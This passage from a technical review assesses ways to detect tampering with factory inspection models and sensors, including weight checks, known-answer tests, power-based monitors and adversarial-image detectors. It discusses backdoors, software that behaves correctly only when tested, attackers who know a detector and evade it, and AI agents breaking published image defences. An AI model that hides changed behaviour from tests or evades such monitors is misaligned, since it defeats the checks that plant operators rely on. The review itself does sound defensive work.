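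| Mantissa bits (its fine digits) | 70–75% | 10–15% |

Changes to the fine digits usually do little harm, so the last row is less worrying than it looks. The monitor added less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. With only 20 counters, the extra running time fell to about 6% and accuracy was 93.6%.

The detection and overhead figures describe different devices. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection on a graphics card, with software imitating the counters and a large combination of three classifiers making the decision. They calculated the overhead from a chip design with a much smaller detector, a network of 28 neurons, and give no separate detection rates for it. One of the most informative statistics was the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the right answer. Loss can't be calculated at a working inspection station, because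 the right answer isn't known there.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for a factory. If a 3% false alarm rate applied to each of the Bosch station's 36 pictures, BARE-AI would raise about one false alarm per needle. The statistics also depend on the pictures, so a batch of shinier steel could shift the statistics even if the weights stayed the same. Rahaman and colleagues leave studying the effect of such harmless changes to future work.

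*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's stored weights. It computes check bits from the important digits of the weights and uses a secret key to hide them in the least important digits, where they barely affect accuracy. A small circuit recomputes the check bits as the weights travel from memory to the processor. In simulation, the circuit flagged all 70,192 injected single-bit faults, which covered every bit position. It raised no false flags on 100 pictures with intact weights. The circuit added 0.41% to chip area and 0.63% to power use, with no delay and no extra memory.

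This check doesn't use the pictures, so shinier steel can't trigger it. The circuit also flagged a model that lacked the hidden check bits, so it should expose a swapped file unless the attacker has the key. SANAI therefore looks better suited to a factory than BARE-AI, at least in theory. Neither can distinguish an attack from ageing memory, and neither can be added to a camera station the plant already owns, because both are built into the chip.

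Both designs can also repair weights. In one test, 500 targeted flips cut an image model's accuracy to 10.1%, and SANAI's software restored it to 94.9%, almost its original level. On a harder set of images, the same type of model stayed at 1.5% because the software protected only a tenth of the weights. BARE-AI's repair is less exact because it resets suspicious weights to an average value. A plant that has an approved file can reload it instead.

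### Models that are supposed to change

A hash comparison fails after every legitimate update, as it would for the pump model that STMicroelectronics retrained on site.

Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023), in *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, tried to check a model's integrity with a watermark. To mark a model, they trained it on its normal data plus random inputs with random labels. They kept the random inputs that the original model got wrong and the marked model got right as a secret key set. A high score on the key set is supposed to show that a model is still the marked one, even after further training on new data.

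The results were weak. On water-quality data, models without the watermark scored 84% with the shortest key and 63% with the longest, although guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. Accuracy on the real task fell from 67% with the shortest key to 61% with the longest. Hoque and colleagues report no test on a tampered model, so the experiment doesn't show that the method detects tampering. A watermark that survives honest retraining may also survive malicious retraining. Other researchers have designed fragile watermarks, which break when anyone retrains the model, but these are no better than a hash for a model that is regularly updated.

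Later work on watermarks has mostly concerned ownership. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which no watermark reliably survived both further training and pruning (removing weights that the model doesn't need). *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a watermark that stayed stable during further training. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* works without a watermark, by looking for similarities that a language model inherits from the model it came from. This could help prove that somebody copied a model, but it is much less useful against tampering, because a tampered model usually comes from the approved one too.

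For integrity, keeping records looks more promising than marking the weights. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a move from ordinary logs, which people can edit, to linked hashes of the data, training code, settings and weights. A single top hash covers the whole record, so changing any entry changes that hash. Each time the pump retrained, it would add a signed entry with hashes of the old weights, the new readings and the new weights.

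If the maker also had the readings, it could repeat the training and check whether it got the same weights. This works only if training gives exactly the same result each time, and *AI Integrity* notes that it usually doesn't. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes attaching to an updated language model a mathematical proof that it was trained on approved data under approved rules. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system for recording a model's whole history, but leaves partial updates from many separate devices to future work. A fleet of pumps that learn together would produce such updates.

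A complete record shows that an update followed the approved procedure, but not that the readings were genuine. Manipulated readings would therefore produce a bad model even if the record were complete. Makers can avoid much of this problem by letting less of the model change. With Ney and Wehn's single adjustable number, for example, the maker can hash the weights as usual and check that the number is within a permitted range.

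### Known-answer tests with stored data

Known-answer tests also work after an update, because they check whether the model gets known cases right rather than whether its weights are identical.

In the simplest bench test, the station runs perhaps 200 archived needle pictures through its normal software and compares the results with those from the day of approval. Comparing scores catches smaller changes than comparing verdicts. If the score for a defect drops from 0.83 to 0.61, the needle still fails at a threshold of 0.50, so the change shows up only in the score. A legitimate software update can also shift the scores, so the plant has to record new reference values after each update.

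Some inputs reveal changes to a model better than others. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes one earlier method that uses inputs close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can change the model's classification. Another uses specially chosen inputs and checks the values that enter the last layer. Both methods depend on the model's owner to create the inputs, and an owner may refuse because the inputs could reveal how the model works.

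Stored data would suit the pump well because the recordings are small. One recording of 800 readings in each of three directions takes about 5 kilobytes at two bytes a reading, so the maker could send a new one with each challenge. But stored data bypass the sensor, and at the camera station they also bypass the lamp and the lens.

### Known-answer tests with real parts

Manufacturers commonly test the whole inspection chain at the start of a shift by running through it real parts whose condition is known. Some call the defective ones "red rabbits". Food plants similarly send small metal test pieces along the belt to check their metal detectors.

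For the needles, an operator could take numbered parts from a locked box, shuffle them and send them through at normal speed. Each defective part should end up in the reject bin, so the test also covers the reject mechanism. If one gets through, the plant stops the line and reinspects everything made since the last successful test.

Suppose tampering makes the station miss 30% of one type of defect. All ten parts with that defect would still be rejected with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the test reveals the tampering with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Smaller effects need many more parts:

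| Share of defects missed | Chance that ten parts reveal it | Parts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

These numbers apply to one type of defect, so a plant that looks for five types needs five sets of parts. They also assume that each part has the same independent chance of being missed. But tampering might hide only the faintest scratches. The model would then still catch ten deeply scratched parts every morning, and repeating the test for a year would add almost no evidence. Each set should include defects close to the limit, and the plant should swap parts in and out.

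Even an untampered station misses some defects. If it normally misses 1% of these, a test of ten defective parts will have at least one miss about 10% of the time. With one test per shift and three shifts a day, a plant that reacts to any miss will have a false alarm every three or four days. If it reacts only to two or more misses, false alarms drop to about one in 78 days, but the chance of detecting tampering falls from 97% to 85% when the tampering makes the station miss 30% of the defects.

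Detecting the opposite problem, a station that rejects too many parts, requires carefully selected known good parts. With its rules in place, the Bosch station rejected 30 of 276 good needles, so about 68% of random sets of ten good needles would include at least one that it rejects. The plant should use good needles that the station has accepted many times. It also has to measure them independently now and then, because handling can scratch a good part or leave oil on it.

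If the stored pictures pass and the real parts fail, the cause is probably the lamp, the lens, the camera position, the reject mechanism or the parts themselves. If both fail, the model, the image preparation and the threshold are more likely causes. This narrows the search but doesn't show whether the fault was deliberate, because a dirty lens and a deliberately smeared one give the same result.

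Neither version of the test can detect a backdoor if no test input contains its trigger. The tampering then causes no misses on the test parts, so the chance of detection is 1 − 1^10 = 0 with ten parts and would still be 0 with a thousand. Even someone with full access to the weights may not be able to find a backdoor of the undetectable kind described earlier.

Altered software could also behave correctly only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A test that always comes at the start of the morning, with the same ten needles, is easy to recognise, so some reference parts should go through unannounced in the middle of production.

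### Measuring the power use of a sealed model

A customer who buys a pump with a sealed model can't read the model's weights and may not trust the maker to supply test inputs. Michscan is a method for this situation that measures the electrical power a chip uses while running the model. That power depends slightly on the weights. Other researchers have used power measurements to examine a model's inputs, which the next section covers.

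The method starts with a device in a trusted state. Paul and Zuzak ran the model 500 times on the same randomly chosen input and recorded the power each time. They filtered each recording to a narrow band around 225 kilohertz, where the board's computing activity showed up. They picked one recording at random as the template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 correlated with it, which gave 499 trusted similarity scores.

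To check the device later, they ran the same input five more times and obtained five new scores. The Mann-Whitney test compares the two groups by rank alone. It sorts all 504 scores from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the five new ones to get R₁, and calculates

U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁,

where n₁ = 5 and n₂ = 499. If nothing has changed, the new scores should be scattered among the old ones and U should be around 1,248. If all five are lower than every trusted score, R₁ is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and U reaches its maximum of 2,495. With independent measurements from an unchanged device, the probability of that is about one in 266 billion. Michscan raises an alarm when the probability of the observed ranks falls below one in 100,000.

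Paul and Zuzak tested this on one type of microcontroller, an STM32F303RC with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. They used four small models, one for recognising spoken keywords and three for classifying images. For each model they made 100 versions with a backdoor, 100 with the last layer retrained on wrong labels, and 100 with four altered weights in the last layer. They also tested each unmodified model 100 times, for 1,600 cases in total. The table gives the range across the four models, out of 100 cases of each kind per model.

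| | Three runs per decision | Five runs per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors detected | 59–84 | 100 |
| Retrained last layers detected | 43–77 | 100 |
| Altered weights detected | 9–27 | 100 |
| Unmodified models flagged | 26–77 | 0 |

With five runs, Michscan detected all 1,200 modified models and flagged none of the 400 unmodified ones. In a further test on one model, it detected even single-bit changes. It found the backdoors without a test input chosen to contain a trigger, because the changed weights alter the power use anyway. This advantage over known-answer tests applies only to backdoors added after the template was recorded, since an earlier one would be part of the template.

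The results with three runs are strange, though. A valid test with a threshold of one in 100,000 should almost never flag an unmodified model, however few runs it uses. If Paul and Zuzak kept the same threshold, false alarms in 26 to 77 cases out of 100 mean that the calculated probabilities are badly wrong for three runs. The probabilities may be accurate for five runs, but it would be unwise to treat them as real false alarm rates.

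The 400 correct results are a better guide, and they are compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.75%. For 1,000 pumps checked once a day, that could mean seven false alarms a day. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 400 cases were repeated laboratory measurements of four models rather than 400 different devices in the field.

Differences between units are the easiest problem to handle, but handling them takes extra work. Power use varies from chip to chip, so every device needs its own template, and a new one after every change to the model. The pump maker would have to record 500 runs on each pump before delivery. Each pump would also need a circuit to measure the chip's power use, and the laboratory equipment took 96 million samples a second. The experimenters programmed the board to signal the start and end of each layer so that they could line up the recordings.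 They suggest ways to do without these signals but didn't test them.

Temperature is harder to deal with. Paul and Zuzak list it among the natural causes of variation, but they report no tests at different temperatures. As an invented example, suppose a pump's trusted scores lie between 0.90 and 0.96 in a warm laboratory, but the same pump scores around 0.88 in a cold cellar. Every check would then raise an alarm. More runs would make the alarms more certain, because the power use has changed and the test detects only whether it has changed. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that failing components and environmental factors can also trigger an alarm, and that Michscan can't identify the cause.

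The maker could record trusted scores at several temperatures and compare each new score with those recorded at the nearest temperature. That seems workable, but it multiplies the work per pump, and nobody knows how sensitive the check would remain. Pooling the scores from all temperatures would be simpler, but the wider range of normal scores could hide small changes to the weights.

Ageing is harder to correct for, because the maker can't record in advance how a particular pump's electronics will behave after eight years. Paul and Zuzak tested no aged boards. A technician could record a new template during a service visit, but would first have to confirm by some other means that the pump still runs the approved model. Otherwise the template could come from a tampered model, and later checks would accept that model.

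## Laboratory tests of scoring camera images for manipulation

An intact model can still give a wrong verdict if someone alters the picture it receives. Testing the station with known defective parts won't reveal this if the attacker doesn't alter the pictures of those parts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check every picture before the station acts on the verdict. A program gives each picture an anomaly score, which measures how much the picture differs from normal data, and sets aside any picture that scores above a threshold.

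*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) sets the threshold so that 5% of clean pictures score above it, using different pictures from those used to build the detector. Reusing the same pictures would make the false alarm rate look too low, because a detector fits the pictures it was built from unusually well.

### How the scores work

Reconstruction error relies on an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from that list. Engineers train it on normal pictures only, so it tends to rebuild anything else badly. The score is the average squared difference between the N pixels of the original, x, and those of the rebuilt picture, x̂:

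E = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

Suppose a normal needle picture is reconstructed with errors of about 2 brightness levels out of 255, so E is about 4. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and is reconstructed with an error of 100 levels raises E to about 104. An oil film that covers 5% and is reconstructed with an error of 50 levels raises E to about 129, so the harmless oil film scores higher than the sticker. A faint alteration of 2 levels at every pixel raises E only to about 8. *AutoDetect* (2025), which uses an autoencoder to look for poisoned training images in a military setting, also warns that methods for finding product defects may not be the best for finding manipulation.

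Other scores use the inspection model's features, the internal numbers it calculates from a picture before reaching a verdict. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features, x, lie from the average for normal pictures, μ:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. In an invented case with two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the formula becomes D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36, where a and b are the features' deviations from their averages.

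| Picture | a | b | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but normal needle | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Manipulated picture | +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Normal needle, dimmer lamp | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

If the features follow a normal distribution, 5% of clean pictures have a distance above 2.45. With that threshold, the detector accepts the picture with the unusual needle and flags the manipulated one, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average. It also flags the picture with the dimmer lamp.

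A program can also compare the model's predictions for the original picture and for a simplified copy, such as one with slight blur or fewer brightness levels. Adversarial changes are often fragile, so simplifying the picture may remove their effect. If the model gives a 97% probability of "good" for the original and 31% for the copy, the disagreement is 0.66 and the picture is worth checking. But simplifying can also erase a faint scratch, so real defects may cause disagreement too.

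*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) reports tests of simplification on pictures of the upper part of Philips baby soothers. Three of four attack methods reduced an inspection model's accuracy from between 93% and 98% to below 30%. Three kinds of simplification each restored accuracy to 98% against one method but failed against two others. The engineers fed the simplified pictures to the model and did not calculate a disagreement score. But where simplification fails, the model gives the same wrong verdict for both versions of a picture, so the score would probably stay low.

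ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on an industrial security alliance's blog, recommends randomly compressing, cropping or slightly blurring pictures before they reach the model. The soother results suggest that this would help against only some attacks.

### Shaver parts and circuit boards

Philips also supplied pictures for a two-layer design. In the first layer, a model checks each picture for tampering. Only pictures that pass go to the second layer, where an ordinary inspection model looks for defects. Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, tested the first layer on 1,194 pictures of a decorative shaver part, some of them altered with a single attack method.

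The researchers described each picture in three ways: by features from a standard image network, by a count of its grey levels, and by its structural similarity to a plain white image. They then compared KMeans, which sorts pictures into groups without labels, with two models that learn from labelled examples. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation), KMeans scored 1 with every description, while the other two models never scored above 0.023.

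These perfect scores are hard to believe and deserve little weight, because the evaluation probably contains an error. KMeans with two groups divides the data along a flat boundary, and logistic regression, one of the models trained on labelled data, can learn any flat boundary. If such a boundary separates the pictures perfectly, logistic regression should come close to finding it.

In a separate test, another grouping method, DBSCAN, got at most one picture wrong when it used similarity to white. This result is more plausible because, as Rožanec and colleagues mention, people could easily see the alterations. They leave open whether the method would work on fainter ones.

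The papers describe no unmanipulated pictures taken with a dirty lens, a new lamp or a new part variant. The lamp is a particular worry because a dimmer one changes both how bright a picture is and how much its brightness varies from place to place. Similarity to a plain white image depends only on these two properties, since the white image contains no structure.

The University of Florida filter uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random values. Unusual items end up alone after only a few splits, so they get high anomaly scores. Ghosh, Roy and colleagues trained the forest in 2024 on features of clean circuit-board pictures (*SHIELD-PCB*). Their inspection model sorted components such as capacitors and resistors into 20 classes. They also retrained this model on pictures altered with one attack method, then tested it on the pictures the filter let through.

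Ghosh and colleagues report high accuracy for most component types, but no detection rate or false alarm rate for the filter. The accuracy could come from the retraining alone. It could also be overstated, because a filter that throws out difficult but genuine boards leaves an easier test. Software had rotated the clean pictures, changed their brightness and added noise. No other test here came closer to simulating a new lamp, but these edits aren't the same as changing the lamp. The paper lists differences between board designs as one thing that may make the filter less effective.

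### Manipulated inputs in a chip's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) applies the idea behind Michscan, the pair's power-based check on a model's weights, to the model's inputs. An altered picture may make a model output "6", but the activity in its last layer still differs from the activity for a genuine 6, so the chip's power use differs too. Like Michscan, AdvScan compares new recordings with a trusted template, but it needs a separate template for each class and looks only at the last layer. Engineers pick each template from recordings of about 100 clean inputs. The device then records the power once for each new input and correlates it with the template for the class the model chose. If the correlation is too far from those for clean inputs, the device raises an alarm.

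Paul and Zuzak use a t-test with a threshold of one in 100,000 to decide when a correlation is too far from the clean average. For a single new recording, that puts the limit roughly 4.7 standard deviations from the average. The clean correlations passed a test for normality, but 100 values are too few to confirm the shape of the distribution that far out.

In 318,400 tests on two types of microcontroller, AdvScan missed 40 manipulated inputs and raised no false alarms. When the device held back its output until the check finished, the check added about 1.6 milliseconds to a run of about 1 millisecond. The check can instead run in parallel on a second chip without slowing the model, but then a machine may act on a manipulated input before the alarm comes.

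These are the best figures in this group of tests, but the inputs were handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken words. The clean inputs included no pictures of factory parts, and so no new part variants or parts seen through a dirty lens. An unfamiliar part might well cause unusual activity in the last layer too. Ageing, a hardware fault or a model update can also set off an alarm, as with Michscan, and Paul and Zuzak recommend recording the clean inputs again from time to time.

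They also tested against an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened each alteration until it no longer set off the alarm. In 500 attempts with each attack method, no input both escaped detection and fooled the model. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the attacker changed only the strength of the alteration.

### When attackers know about the detector

Detectors have been failing tougher tests for years. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. They distinguished between attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type and how its makers trained it, and those who know everything about it.

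Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Two of the detectors found at least 98% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of them. They found none when the attacker was fully informed, and the alterations had to be only about 10% larger. On small colour photographs, even with an unaware attacker, the same two detectors found only 70% of altered images and wrongly flagged 40% of unaltered ones.

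Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why this keeps happening. The argument resembles how error-correcting codes work. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "good" and 111 for "bad". A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, but will correct it to 111, the closer of the two, even if the sender transmitted 000. The code can therefore detect two flipped digits but correct only one.

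For pictures, suppose a detector works for every alteration up to some size ε. Each altered picture in that range either gets the right verdict or sets off the alarm. Now somebody alters a picture by at most ε/2. The detector can then serve to recover the right verdict:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture, and use its verdict if it accepts the picture.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it accepts one, and use the verdict for that one.

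The search always succeeds, because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts only pictures that it classifies correctly. A detector that is robust up to ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. Tramèr also proves the reverse.

The search would take far too long in practice. But Tramèr argues that even a very slow robust classifier would be a breakthrough, because computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robustness. The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a robust classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack, when the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. It is much more likely that the tests were too easy than that the detectors'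 makers had unknowingly solved robust classification.

The same comparison raises doubts about AdvScan, since a chip's power use depends largely on its input. The tests on small photographs included changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If AdvScan's detection rate held for every possible change of that size, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier that withstands almost any change of 0.05 on photographs it normally classifies correctly. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison classified only 44% of photographs correctly under changes of about 0.05. A determined attacker would probably do better against AdvScan than the 500 attempts suggest.

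Tramèr's result doesn't make detection impossible. The proof doesn't cover stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. It also applies only to detectors that use only the image, so it doesn't limit what a plant can detect by also checking its lamp or taking a second measurement.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test against informed attackers much more often, which makes detection methods look worse but gives more useful results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original model unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images altered to fool both. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives the original model's answer. If the original model answers "good" and the verifier gives "good" a probability of 20%, the score is 0.8.

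The researchers set each detector to a false alarm rate of about 5% and then attacked it directly. The table shows the share of successful attacks each detector caught on three standard image sets.

| Detector | Small photos | House numbers | Larger photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, small limit on the change to each pixel | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, limit on the total change instead | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |
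| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Original model's confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The last two rows use the same attack limit as the first. Finding about 40% of attacks is a real improvement over finding almost none. But the second row shows that detection depends heavily on the kind of alteration, and a 5% false alarm rate per picture would mean nearly two false alarms per needle at the Bosch station. The tests also used ordinary photographs, so they don't show how the verifier would react to a new lamp or part.

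In Borji's experiments, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of a kind of heavily altered photograph that scores based on the model's confidence missed entirely. But an attacker who knew about the detector evaded it without making the attack less effective.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector built on models that handle both pictures and text. After training on one attack method, it could still separate clean pictures from ones altered by four other methods. That should help a plant that can't predict which method an attacker will use. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a detector that uses a model's internal features may no longer fit once somebody replaces the model. A new version of the needle network would therefore require a new or adapted detector. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found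 that AI agents could break 13% to 21% of real published image defences on their own, and today's models would probably break more.

### New lamps and new parts

The best evidence on the effects of harmless changes comes from research on detecting defects, which uses many of the same features and distances. *SPARC* (2026) compares results for PatchCore, a widely used defect detector, on two sets of pictures. On the older set, taken under steady conditions, PatchCore scored a defective part higher than a good one 99.1% of the time. On the newer set, where backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints changed, it did so 71.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop comes from the newer set's more difficult parts and defects, but comparisons within that set confirm that changing the viewpoint makes detection substantially worse.

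The effect varies a lot with the type of lighting change. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) breaks down results on MVTec AD 2, a set of industrial images taken under several lighting conditions. Overexposure slightly improved one version of a detector, while two other lighting changes lowered its score by 5.1 and 6.7 percentage points. For a different detector, *SuperAD* (2025) cites a 51.1% drop in a score for locating defects under mixed lighting. A plant can't assume that a detector that works under a brighter lamp will also work when the lamp is moved.

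A tampering score built on such features would probably rise when someone installs a new lamp. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) even concludes that most industrial anomaly detectors could be used to detect drift.

One remedy is to filter out harmless variation before scoring. *NFAD* (2026) does this for changes that affect the whole picture, and reports better defect detection on artificially degraded pictures. However, a filter that removes the effect of lighting also removes the evidence if somebody deliberately dims the lamp. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) also cites a warning that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones, so before relying on a score, a plant should photograph its own good parts with a smeared lens, a replacement lamp and each part variant, and count the false alarms.

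### Checks nearer the sensor

Checks on the camera itself are less ambitious than anomaly scores, but an alarm from one of them is often easier to interpret.

Repeated frames are the simplest case, and the station can detect them by hashing each frame and comparing the result with earlier hashes. Because of random sensor noise, two raw pictures of the same needle practically never match in every pixel, so an exact match means that the system has delivered an old picture again, through an attack or a frozen camera driver. With 36 pictures per needle and one needle every ten seconds, a day's hashes take up only about 10 megabytes. The check misses a repeated picture that differs even slightly from the first copy.

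The plant can check image brightness against the recorded exposure data. On a camera with a linear response, doubling the exposure time from 15 to 30 milliseconds should roughly double the raw pixel values, as long as none of them reaches the maximum. If a fixed grey patch in the background becomes 20% darker while the recorded exposure and gain (electronic amplification) stay the same, the lamp, the lens or the data has changed. If the exposure setting has also changed, the plant can look up who changed it. New steel or a new part variant doesn't affect the patch much.

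A camera's noise pattern can show whether a picture came from the expected camera. Each pixel on a sensor is slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, and this pattern is fairly stable. Engineers estimate the pattern, K, by averaging the noise in many pictures from that camera. For a new picture, I, they subtract a smoothed copy to isolate the noise, W, and calculate how strongly W correlates with I × K. A low correlation suggests a different camera or heavy editing, and a low value in one region suggests that somebody replaced that region.

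Identifying the source camera is an established task in image forensics, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) lists work on it from 2009. The check needs the raw frame, because shrinking a picture, as the Bosch software does, would blur much of the pattern. A legitimate replacement camera fails the check until engineers record its pattern. The check does not detect a sticker on the needle, because the right camera took the picture.

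A second camera can help detect altered data if it photographs the same surface and sends its pictures over a separate connection. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents a dataset with 120 pictures of each part, taken from several angles under ten lighting settings, and suggests that combining them could substantially improve analysis. The paper studies defects, not tampering, so it supports using a second camera only indirectly. Glare and viewing angle will also sometimes make two cameras disagree when neither has been tampered with. If they disagree on 2% of needles, a plant that makes 5,000 a day will have 100 to check by hand each day.

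ISAGCA's post also suggests comparing the camera's result with measurements that don't depend on the lamp or lens, such as torque, pressure or a barcode. If the anomaly scores jump, a barcode reader could confirm that a new part variant is on the line, but not that the parts are good.

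## Tests on process sensors in testbeds and simulated plants

Most factory sensors report one number at a time, such as a level, a flow or a temperature, and a single number is easy to falsify. But the readings from a process are physically related, so a false value may contradict the others. Research on detecting these contradictions relies heavily on recordings from two experimental water plants and on a simulated chemical plant.

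### Two water plants and a simulated chemical plant

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working, room-sized water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its six stages, which include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis, can produce five gallons of clean water a minute (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*). The standard recording, from December 2015, covers eleven days and has one value per second from each of 51 sensors and actuators. The plant ran normally for seven days, then researchers staged 36 attacks over the next four.

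WADI, from the same university, is a water distribution testbed. According to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), it has 123 channels, about a quarter of which hardly change in normal operation. The version of the recording used in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with a total of 15 attacks.

Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant, in 1993. A recent version has 52 sensor values and 28 types of fault, with 100 simulated runs for each type.

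SWaT and WADI have real pumps, valves and PLCs, so their hardware resembles that of a factory. Their processes are much more like those of a dairy or paint plant than that of a line that makes fuel injector needles, because water flows through continuously and nobody switches to a new part variant. The two testbeds are a fairly good match for the pump in a customer's cellar. Tennessee Eastman has the complexity of a large chemical factory, but its simulated sensors don't get dirty as real ones do. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, for example, leaves SWaT's chemical sensors out of training because their baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings.

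### Three detectors on one tank

Suppose a pump draws 40 litres a minute from a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres while the inlet is closed, so the level falls by 20 millimetres a minute. The sensor reports 840, 820 and 800 millimetres at one-minute intervals. Then its reading freezes at 800 because of tampering or a fault.

A prediction detector estimates the next reading from the recent ones. If a pump is draining a tank and the level reading freezes at 800 millimetres, the detector at first predicts 780. The residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported levels, is then 20 millimetres. If normal residuals stay below 5, the detector raises an alarm. But if it uses only the level, it soon predicts 800, as it would with the pump switched off, and the residual returns to zero. If it also uses the pump's state and the flow meter, it keeps predicting a fall of 20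 millimetres, and the residual stays at 20. To detect smaller deviations, engineers can add up the residuals with the cumulative sum test.

A reconstruction detector takes all the readings together, compresses them and rebuilds them, as an autoencoder does with pictures. In training it has seen two patterns: pump on, flow 40, level change −20; and pump off, flow 0, level change 0. Now it receives pump on, flow 40, level change 0. Each of these values is normal by itself. The network might rebuild them as pump on, flow 38, level change −17, for an average squared error of (0 + 2² + 17²)/3, or about 98. If normal readings give errors of about 1, the combination stands out. (Engineers would first rescale the values so that millimetres and litres count equally.)

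An invariant detector checks a fixed physical relation. For the tank, it is

floor area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time.

Over ten minutes the pump removes 400 litres, so the level should fall by 200 millimetres. If the reported fall is only 150 millimetres, 100 litres are unaccounted for. An operator can understand this alarm and check it with a dipstick. A flow meter that reads 2% too high adds an error of 4 millimetres over ten minutes, and the error grows the longer the detector adds up the flow. Leaks also cause a mismatch. Some processes have no such simple relation. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* points out that linear mass balances don't apply to the heating loops in HAI, another testbed, which connects real controllers to a partly simulated plant.

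None of the three detects false readings that agree with one another and with the process model.

### Normal days that look like attacks

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared five published detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. For each detector, they measured how far its residuals lay from those of the normal training days and set a threshold that 1% of the training readings exceeded. On SWaT's later days, four of the detectors each flagged about 80% of the normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

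The plant had evidently changed between the two periods, and Shi and colleagues can't tell why. To adjust for the change, they recalculated the reference (the record of what normal residuals look like) every hour from an earlier 12-hour window, pausing the updates while alarms were unusually frequent. The table shows how often a random attack reading scored higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

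| Detector | SWaT, fixed reference | SWaT, updated | WADI, fixed reference | WADI, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 81% | 80% | 45% | 79% |
| FuSAGNet | 85% | 92% | 46% | 77% |
| TranAD | 43% | 39% | 58% | 79% |
| NSIBF | 84% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| GeCo | 89% | 52% | 68% | 58% |

Updating greatly improved three detectors on WADI but made GeCo much worse on SWaT. One danger is that a long attack becomes part of the reference, which is also a problem for retraining and is covered in the next section. Shi and colleagues got the best average, 81%, by updating only where typical scores had risen far above their usual level. Never updating averaged 75%, and always updating averaged 76%. However, they calculated this after the fact from complete recordings, which a plant can't do. The rule also worked poorly on a set of short batch processes, which is discouraging for factories that make things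 in batches.

GeCo's results also show that a process model isn't always the best choice. GeCo ranked first of the five on SWaT with a fixed reference, but well behind NSIBF on WADI.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested how easily altered readings mislead networks that diagnose faults. The networks are small by current standards, but the researchers ran every attack against every defence, which few studies do.

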